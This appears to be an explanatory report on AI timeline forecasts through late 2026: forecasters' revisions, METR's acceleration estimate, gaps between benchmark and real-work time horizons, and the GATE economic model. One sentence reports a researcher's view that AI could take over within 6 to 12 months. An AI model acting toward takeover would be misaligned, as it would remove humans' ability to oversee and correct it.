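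Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years. A year and a half of that shift came in August 2025, before the new model existed. In November he explained that events were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Several newspapers then greatly overstated the delay. The AI Futures Project lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other outlets that compared the team's old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Some also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's settings. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's new TED-AI median of January 2035 gives a delay of eight years, twice the actual change in his median.

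### Why they moved earlier in April and August 2026

In April the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's AC median about 18 months earlier and Lifland's by a similar amount. It cited new models, METR's revised task suite, a shorter doubling time for the time horizon, and Kokotajlo's decision to lower the horizon required for AC from three years to one. Only Kokotajlo is on record as lowering that threshold, but Lifland's date moved about as far, so most of the shift probably came from the measured trend.

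Part of that trend came from METR remeasuring old models with revised tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Lifland cut his estimate by about the same proportion, from 5.5 months to 4.5. He and Kokotajlo also looked at new models, which had stayed on the faster trend, so the revision wasn't just an effect of the new tasks. But the forecasters didn't publish how much the new tasks and the new models each contributed.

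They gave some weight to company researchers who kept predicting earlier dates for automated AI research than their own forecasts did. They reasoned that if nobody at the AI companies expected AC before 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then, so the fact that some people there do expect it must count slightly in its favor. The effect was small because many other researchers expect AC later.

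In August the AC medians moved another six or seven months earlier, which the forecasters described as a small change. They had altered several things at once, as the AI Futures Project explains:

- They added the methods based on coding uplift and revenue.
- They raised their estimate of how fast events were moving relative to *AI 2027*.
- They dropped an approximation in which AI wasn't yet speeding up research. The old version would have made AC arrive too early.
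- They clarified that their forecasts assume development at full technical speed. Previously some had explicitly made that assumption, while their published notes implied an allowance for non-technical delays.

The first change was to the method, the second reflected new data, the third corrected the model, and the fourth changed what they were forecasting. Nobody has published how many months each contributed.

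The forecasters also adjusted the model's output differently. Kokotajlo moved its AC date one month earlier. Lifland moved his later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in April 2025, when the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead considered the model overconfident and cut its probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

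In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, Claude Opus 5 had already matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland made small changes to his estimates in response, raising the top researcher's advantage in taste over the median researcher from 3.7x to 4x and slightly increasing how fast AI's taste improves.

### The revision of November 2026

METR published its estimate on November 5. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied AI was accelerating progress by 1.7x. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three sets, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

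The forecasters reacted by trying several simpler methods and a filtered version of the old model. All dates in this table are for SAR.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste | AI's recent improvement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
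| Uplift per ECI point | Each point adds more uplift than the one before | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated each research task | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | Strong feedback without more chips | During 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

SAR could come before the latest date, mid-2028, because that estimate leaves out the effect of further automation on the pace of progress, and the forecasters think the growth may be faster than exponential. It could also come later, because staff may exaggerate their uplift. The two dates for uplift per ECI point depend on when the automation happened. The date is July if there was almost no automation a year earlier, since all the gain is then recent and the trend is steeper. It is December if, as staff report, some of the gain came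 earlier.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, also reached a similar date from the automation data. Mowshowitz quotes his estimate that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because AI in the simulations that passed the filter usually had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that pass only the November test. The February date therefore depends on how the acceleration changed during the year as well as its latest value.

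A more basic problem with filtering is that it keeps the structure of a model that has just failed, and assumes that the few simulations with the right acceleration produce it for the right reasons. If the real cause lies outside the model, those simulations may predict 2027 poorly. Lifland and colleagues examined possible explanations for the failure but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the work might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main result.

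The agreement between the six methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four of them start from data about Anthropic: its estimated acceleration, the uplift its employees report, or its automation levels. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR's interpretation is wrong, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

### How much a single report can support

Lifland and colleagues had other evidence, but they call METR's report the biggest single influence on their revision. To see how strong the report's evidence had to be, suppose a forecaster had given a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7x. If METR's findings are ten times as likely with an acceleration that large as with a smaller one, the forecaster should raise that chance to 29%. Raising it to 50% would require findings 24 times as likely.

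Few forecasters trust a model that much, though. If a forecaster had allowed a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of such an acceleration in that case, their starting probability would have been 9%. Findings ten times as likely with the acceleration as without it would then raise it to 50%. A large revision is therefore reasonable for a forecaster who already doubted the model, but harder to justify for one who believed it.

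The filtered model goes further because it treats 1.7x as certain, but METR said a total acceleration of 1.3x wouldn't surprise it. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be 1.24x, within the range of 1.15x to 1.3x that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. That result would have given him little reason to change his forecast.

The report may also deserve more weight than its public numbers alone would justify. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR may have had a stronger case than it could publish. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the researchers' expectations led them to find one. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. The two estimates aren't independent, though, since both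 concern the same company and probably rely on much of the same data.

METR's time horizon for public models is a more independent check. METR updated it ten days after the new forecasts, and the doubling time hadn't shrunk any further, so the best-known public trend didn't yet show the acceleration. The acceleration could still be real, because the tasks had changed and the strongest models inside Anthropic weren't public.

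The forecast for TED-AI requires still more evidence than the report can provide. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect a long wait accept that AI may soon automate that research, but think that progress in other fields will require data that is slow to collect. For instance, an AI researcher can't learn to run a difficult negotiation from experiments on a company's chips. METR's findings don't bear on this disagreement, so they shouldn't change the mind of someone who doubts the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed the findings, but became less comfortable doing so after more thought and new evidence.

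Tom Davidson, whose simple model is in the table, also separates the two steps. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he considers the case for an early automation of AI research strong, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realized. He considers the case that progress will then keep accelerating only moderately stronger. A twofold speedup rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop the feedback almost immediately, but the shortage could still take effect later.

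Davidson adds that the acceleration matters even if AI labor didn't cause it, because each unit of research effort must then be producing more progress than forecasters thought. That would also strengthen the feedback once AI does the research. The argument is weaker if, as Tadepalli argues, the extra effort came from more chips for experiments, since companies can't keep increasing those at the same rate.

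METR's report therefore justifies a large change in forecasts for SAR, but putting the median in 2027 means accepting the report's central estimate with nearly no adjustment. A probability of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 also depends on AI advancing quickly from AI research to everything else, and the report contains no evidence that it would.

### What other forecasters expect

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the revision but not its size. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. According to the same post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks many people were reacting late to what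 AI companies had been saying for months.

Cotra wrote in November that naively extrapolating the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. She presented this as the result of letting the feedback compound, not as an outcome to which she assigns a 50% chance. She also considered the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, had already revised its view toward faster progress in 2026. It had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It had expected AI's time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now puts the ratio at around 20. But it thinks the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

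Larger groups give much later dates, all from before METR's report.

| Group | Forecast published | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus community | July 2026 | First "general" AI | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2024 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |

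Different definitions explain some of the gap, since the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI also has to be affordable and on sale. But the institute's experts and the AI Futures Project's forecasters clearly disagree about AI itself too. The median expert gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of the 80% chance that it arrives this century), while the forecasters gave at least a 35% chance of TED-AI by 2027.

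### How AI 2027 has done so far

Kokotajlo and Lifland test their *AI 2027* scenario by measuring how fast real events are moving relative to it. At a pace of 75%, a year of real progress matches nine months in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the pace at about 65% in February. They raised this to 75% in July as more data came in, and by August the range was 70% to 90%.

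The result depends on how they average. In February, grouping the predictions into categories gave 58% to 66%. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide. The individual results also vary widely:

- **Coding benchmark.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
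- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Company value.** OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Time horizon.** Growth was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph the team had originally shared, which contained an error.

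Some of the forecasters' grades are unreliable, as their scores for research uplift (how much AI speeds up progress) show. In August they put uplift far behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. In November they judged it to be five months ahead. AI improved in between, but much of the swing must come from new estimates of uplift, which is hard to observe.

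The scenario was faster than the forecasters' medians, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean they were too optimistic overall. The scenario put full coding automation in early 2027. If progress continues at 70% to 90% of that pace, full automation would come between mid-2027 and early 2028, still earlier than the 2030 median that Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, had given for a superhuman coder.

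The political predictions have done worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government has merged the country's leading AI projects and made computing power a top priority by mid-2026, which hasn't happened as far as the AI Futures Project knows. The scenario did come close on China's lag, which it put at six months when the actual figure was about seven. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. That forecast correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its claims about politics and culture were wrong. Extending a trend works for computing power and benchmark scores, but Nardo thinks politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI.

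### Whether forecasters have been too slow

Less than two months after predicting a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, Cotra raised her estimate to over 100 hours. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, each at least once.

The best measured horizon in November was about 40 hours, and at the latest doubling time it would be a little over 50 hours by the end of December. Her January forecast was too low, but her March forecast now looks too high by a factor of about two. METR's new tasks are more open-ended than the ones she had in mind, which may explain part of the difference. She had warned that the 12-hour estimate was very noisy, so a forecaster who reacted to it less strongly might have come closer.

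Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many predictions with 18 months of AI progress. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

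| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
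| *AI 2027* | $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers' 2054 estimate, from a December 2024 survey, was almost three decades too late. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. One of Todd's mistakes was to forecast a rate between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, when the faster one continued. Another was to expect benchmark scores to rise by equal amounts. On a logarithmic trend, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% next doubles to 8%.

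Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. In a separate survey about 2025, the median respondent expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to be 88% by the end of the year, and it was 81%. The same people underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI concluded that the benchmarks forecasters had overestimated gave them, as a group, little reason to change their views. Todd's examples include mathematics, where progress was exceptionally fast, so they may exaggerate how much people underestimated progress in general. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

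Lifland's older forecasts are evidence that he updated too slowly. His AGI median was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to guess the direction of the next revision, so five moves in a row toward earlier dates suggest that each was too small. He had deliberately discounted the views of people in AI because he suspected they were biased toward early dates. Kokotajlo's median fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020, then stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 until January 2026. His early figures are rough, and the one from late 2020 was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

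These records show how well people predicted scores and revenue. They don't directly test forecasts for AC, SAR or TED-AI, which also depend on the threshold chosen for full automation and the assumed strength of the feedback. Someone could therefore have predicted every benchmark in Todd's table correctly and still be wrong about SAR by ten years.

The first real tests of these forecasts are close. In August, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a 10% chance to AC by January 2027, and the filtered model's median for SAR is February 2027. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers unlikely. Its author credits Anthropic for making a prediction, but wishes it were more precise and tries to define it well enough to check. The November forecasts have a clearer milestone, but they assume no substantial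 deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments do slow development in 2027, the absence of SAR at the end of the year won't show whether the forecasters were right.

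## The gap between benchmark tasks and real work

An AI with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on benchmark tasks might finish a week of an engineer's ordinary work less than half of the time. If its horizon on ordinary work is much shorter, forecasters who extend the benchmark trend will expect automated research too early unless they allow for the difference.

### What a test leaves out

Most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. At work, one task often depends on another, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Lee expects these complications to matter more as AI takes on tasks that take weeks or months, so the gap could widen.

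Kwa and colleagues at METR listed five such differences themselves, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks limit resources such as money, few penalize a single mistake, and the surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them. The researchers also took the tasks that need at least a minute of a person's time and scored them on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model at the time had a success rate above 30% on the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result. However, the researchers also found that success had improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves. This suggests a gap of constant size, at least for tasks of a few hours.

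Witkin also points out that on issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times as fast as the people METR had hired to do the tasks while being timed. A task that takes a newcomer five hours might therefore take an insider between 17 minutes and an hour. Witkin suspects that timing more specialists would shorten the times for long tasks most, which would make the trend less steep.

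### Code that passes its tests

Software maintainers routinely decide which changes to accept, so their reviews offer a direct check on automatic scoring. METR had maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and they would have rejected about half. Code can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover, ignore the project's conventions or be too hard to maintain. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, so some of the rejected changes may have needed only a small fix.

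Rejections at this rate would shorten a time horizon by far more than half. On its curve, GPT-5 had an 89% chance of passing a ten-minute task. If reviewers accepted half of the work that passed, its chance of producing acceptable work would be about 45%, so its 50% horizon would fall from more than two hours to less than ten minutes. It would have no 80% horizon, because even if it passed every test, only half of its work would be acceptable.

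High reliability matters most when nobody checks the work. If an AI has an 80% chance of completing each of ten tasks, and each depends on the one before, it completes the whole series only 11% of the time. At 99% per task, it completes the series 90% of the time.

A much less reliable AI can still save time if a person checks its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, the AI gets it right 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the average task takes just under two hours, an uplift of about 1.5x. AI can therefore provide a useful speedup today even if its horizon on real work is short. A short horizon is a bigger obstacle to an Automated Coder (AC), which has to replace the people who catch its mistakes.

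### Tasks that require judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that a program can't score. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

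Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs of the newest ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Its staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar is apparently lower than what its researchers would want to use. Two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

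Designing a good evaluation is close to what an AI company's researchers do, so these results are more relevant to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) than to AC. OpenAI's staff described a similar weakness in interviews for the company's November report, where they criticized agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the report examined, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor.

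### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) contains some of the best public data on real tasks. The company estimated how often its agents completed tasks that researchers had delegated to them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and counted a task as completed only if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
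|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks also changed during these months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results differ widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

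Success rates also depend heavily on whether help is allowed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that in September, over half of the 4- to 8-hour tasks OpenAI counted as successful had needed at least one human intervention. If agents completed 25% of such tasks alone, they completed more than 50% when help was allowed. That explains how OpenAI could announce in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". In an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and did not require it to be highly reliable or to work alone.

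Google's October safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved.

METR's formula converts OpenAI's percentages into approximate horizons. Using the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon would take 19 months to double at its current rate.

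The two rates differ because success on the longer tasks rose proportionally more, which made the curve flatter. On a flatter curve, success reaches 80% only on much shorter tasks. The 80% figure is also fragile because it is for tasks far shorter than those in the table. If the agents had completed 38% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have dropped from 16 minutes to under 7, even though the agents had done better.

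### Naam's argument

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the companies' data to argue that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the time horizon that METR's trend implies, then compares this with the horizon inside the company. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times the internal ones.

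Naam also compares the companies' results with the best AI available from anyone on September 1. That AI's converted 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his central estimate for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He says the gap is growing because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

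He thinks the gap exists partly because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models, but he thinks they should now change their forecasts.

### How much of the gap is real

Naam answers objections about the ECI conversion, Anthropic's possible lead and impossible tasks. The conversion is open to doubt because the ECI covers mathematics and other subjects as well as software.

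METR's direct measurements provide a check that doesn't use the ECI. The newest suggest an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is 29 times the 16 minutes calculated above for OpenAI and 40 times Naam's estimate of 12 minutes. His 33-fold gap therefore doesn't depend on the conversion, but the 133- and 177-fold gaps do, because 26.7 hours is more than three times the horizon METR's measurements suggest.

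A bigger problem is that METR times people who have never seen the task, while OpenAI's figures may describe researchers who know the company's code. If insiders are 5 to 18 times as fast, work that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider between 2.2 and 8 hours. OpenAI's 50% horizon on real tasks was 2.2 hours, so the difference in speed could explain the whole gap at 50% success. A company that wants to replace its own engineers would still face that gap. But in that case the gap would come from how METR timed people rather than from AI failing at messy work, and there would be less reason to expect it to grow.

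Naam's data come from two companies that may be behind Anthropic, but Anthropic would need a lead of about 23 ECI points to explain a 33-fold gap. If the ECI rises 15 points a year and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to 4.5 points, and a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. On software benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by only 3 points.

Anthropic might still use its models more effectively, or have much better ones that it hasn't released. It says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI notes that some of the ratings behind this figure came from Claude. The 26% figure can't be compared with OpenAI's unassisted success rate, and METR's strongest evidence about Anthropic is redacted. Forecasts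 of SAR concern the first company to reach it, so even accurate data on OpenAI and Google can't rule out an early date at Anthropic.

The most important objection is that some real tasks are impossible. METR can discard a task that turns out to be broken, but a researcher may give an agent a bug that nobody can reproduce or an experiment that requires data the company doesn't have, and the agent will fail however capable it is. Removing such tasks from OpenAI's results changes both the size of the gap and how much it grows. The next table assumes that the same share of tasks was impossible in both months and at both task lengths.

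| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time | Benchmark horizon of 8 hours is longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 29x |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 18x |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 11x |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4.3 months | 6x |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the internal horizon would be growing as fast as METR's trend since 2023. The true share probably varies by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the training-run checks, so at most 21% of those were impossible, but they failed at 75% of the inference coding tasks, so the share there could be much larger. Tasks that agents fail only because they lack context any colleague would have don't count as impossible, because those failures are part of the real gap between benchmarks and work.

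### From a gap to a delay

If the gap stays the same size, the horizon on real work follows the benchmark trend with a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. The table uses METR's newest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, and its earlier estimate for the period since 2023, 4.3 months.

| Gap | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 4.3 months each |
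|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.3 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 18x | 4.2 | 15 months | 18 months |
| 33x (Naam, OpenAI) | 5.0 | 18 months | 22 months |
| 41x (Naam, Google) | 5.4 | 19 months | 23 months |
| 133x (Naam, best AI from any company) | 7.1 | 25 months | 30 months |

Some forecasts don't need this correction. In 2025, Lifland set the threshold for superhuman coding at ten years on tasks like METR's but six months on a company's real work, which already allowed for a 20-fold gap. Using a 33-fold gap instead would add less than one doubling, or about three months. Adding the full 18 to 22 months would count the same gap twice. A forecast based on measured uplift doesn't need the correction either, because uplift already reflects how well AI does on real work.

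The correction matters more for someone who assumes that the horizons on benchmark tasks and company tasks are close. Redwood Research, for example, estimates that the horizon on company tasks is a third to a half as long, which implies a delay of only four to seven months. OpenAI's data suggest a larger gap, though the estimates may differ partly because they use different people's time to measure task length.

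If the gap grows, a fixed delay can't correct for it, because the horizon on real work doubles more slowly and falls further behind every year. The next table shows when each horizon would reach one work month. The benchmark column extends METR's measurements at 3.6 months per doubling, and the other two start from OpenAI's October results without adjusting for impossible tasks.

| Success rate | On benchmark tasks | On real tasks, if the gap stays constant | On real tasks, at OpenAI's rate since March |
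|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | July 2027 | August 2028 | May 2029 |
| 80% | March 2028 | July 2029 | 2041 |

Compared with a constant gap, a growing gap adds nine months of delay at 50% success and more than a decade at 80%. Naam's claim that the forecasts are badly wrong about the future therefore depends mostly on the growth of the 80% horizon, which is the least certain number in the comparison. The date in the last cell would be 2030 if 20% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, and 2029 if 30% were.

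OpenAI's data support a substantial gap, probably at least sixfold at 80% success, but they can't show whether it is constant or growing. Even at 50% success, where the estimate is firmer, the internal horizon would have doubled about every 4.2 months, within the range of METR's estimates, if the October rates had been 49% and 37% instead of 46% and 35%. The changing mix of tasks could easily cause a shift of two or three points, and it could also bias the trend in either direction, since researchers may have become better at picking tasks that suit agents or more willing to try difficult ones.

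A company could distinguish the two cases by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks, each restored to its state when a researcher first delegated it. Researchers would also need to attempt some of the tasks the agents failed, to find out how many a person could have done.

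## How models add the delay between capability and use

Even after an AI can do a job well on messy real tasks, it takes time to reach the people who need the job done. Forecasters treat this deployment lag in three ways.

A model can leave out the delay between capability and use, as the AI Futures Model does. This suits forecasts of a milestone such as the Automated Coder (AC), but it doesn't give a date for AI's use in the wider economy.

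Models can add a separate delay to the capability date. If AI can do routine bookkeeping in 2029 and most firms take six years to adopt it, the date for wide use is 2035. The six-year assumption is explicit, so readers can dispute it. However, simple addition ignores any effect that adoption has on AI development.

Forecasters can also make adoption part of an economic model, as Epoch AI's GATE does. Businesses that use AI produce more, and part of the extra output pays for chips, which lead to better AI sooner. However, GATE includes less of the deployment lag than you would expect given its purpose.

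### How GATE gets from chips to output

The technical paper *GATE* (2025) describes a world economy in which an imaginary planner makes every investment decision. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner also decides how many chips train AI and how many run it.

The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on the effective compute behind the largest training run. Above a starting threshold, f rises linearly with the logarithm of that compute until AI can do every task. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start.

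The model then combines all tasks into one quantity of labor, and labor with capital into output:

labor = (∫ taskᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

output = A × labor^0.65 × capital^0.35

Here taskᵢ is the amount of work that people and AI together put into task i, and A is a constant. The default ρ is −0.65, which makes tasks complements, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest.

GATE has only two options for workers displaced by AI: either all of them can move to the remaining tasks, or none can. Suppose chips are so plentiful that AI labor is unlimited on the fraction f of tasks it can do, while capital stays the same. If all displaced workers can move, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people, and output rises by a factor of (1 − f)^(−1.65). If none can move, output rises by a factor of only 1/(1 − f).

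| Share of tasks AI does | Output if workers move | Output if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 30% | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 3.1x | 2.0x |
| 90% | 45x | 10x |

The limits in the table apply if businesses use AI for every task it can do. If AI could do half of all tasks but businesses used it for only a fifth of those, AI would be doing 10% of tasks and the limit would be 1.2x instead of 3.1x. GATE has no setting for the fraction of feasible tasks that businesses use AI for. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) acknowledge the criticism that GATE doesn't explicitly model how technology spreads through the economy.

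### The delays that GATE does include

One delay comes from running costs. An AI can make up for too little training by using more compute when it runs, but this is expensive. If a task ideally needs ten times as much training compute as the largest run so far, GATE's default settings multiply the cost of running AI on it by 10², or 100. The hardest tasks within reach ideally need about 316 times as much training compute and cost 100,000 times the minimum to run. If effective training compute grew 15-fold a year, this extra cost would disappear in about two years. A task can therefore be possible for a year or two before it is cheap enough to be worth automating.

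Another delay comes from the supply of chips. The faster the planner expands the stock, the more each chip costs:

cost multiple = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g)

Here g is the computing power added per year as a share of what already exists. By default, a is two years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory, and χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. For ordinary capital, the multiple is 1 + g/2.

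| New capacity per year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost multiple for chips | Cost multiple for ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3x | 1.05x |
| 50% | 3.8x | 1.25x |
| 100% | 10x | 1.5x |
| 200% | 39x | 2x |

These costs delay wide use because an economy needs chips to run AI as well as to train it. They don't represent the time a hospital needs to change its procedures.

GATE's users can switch on three more frictions. One of them stops workers from changing tasks, as in the last column of the output table. The other two reduce investment:

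- **Research spillovers.** Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, because competitors learn from it too. The planner therefore underestimates the return on research, by a factor of ten in Potlogea and Ho's test.
- **Investor uncertainty.** In the same test, the planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. The optimistic and pessimistic paths look identical up to that point. Once AI passes 30%, the planner rules out the pessimistic path and invests with full confidence.

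The spillover setting alone barely changed initial investment, probably because GATE already assumes steep diminishing returns to research spending. In the model, cutting that spending by 90% slows efficiency growth by only 28%. Adding uncertainty had a larger effect, and the two together reduced initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

With the default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks. With all three frictions, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still passed 30% around full automation. Potlogea and Ho had expected the frictions to slow growth more.

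Potlogea and Ho also regard the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 as extremely unlikely, and real investment supports their doubts. Actual AI spending in 2026 was almost 1% of world output, and even the version with reduced investment starts about 15 times higher. They list several possible reasons for the gap, including expected regulation and the unknown cost of automating physical work, but can't tell which matters most. In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, Mowshowitz worries that a model without regulatory, legal and social frictions leaves out what people most need to know if AI doesn't take off suddenly.

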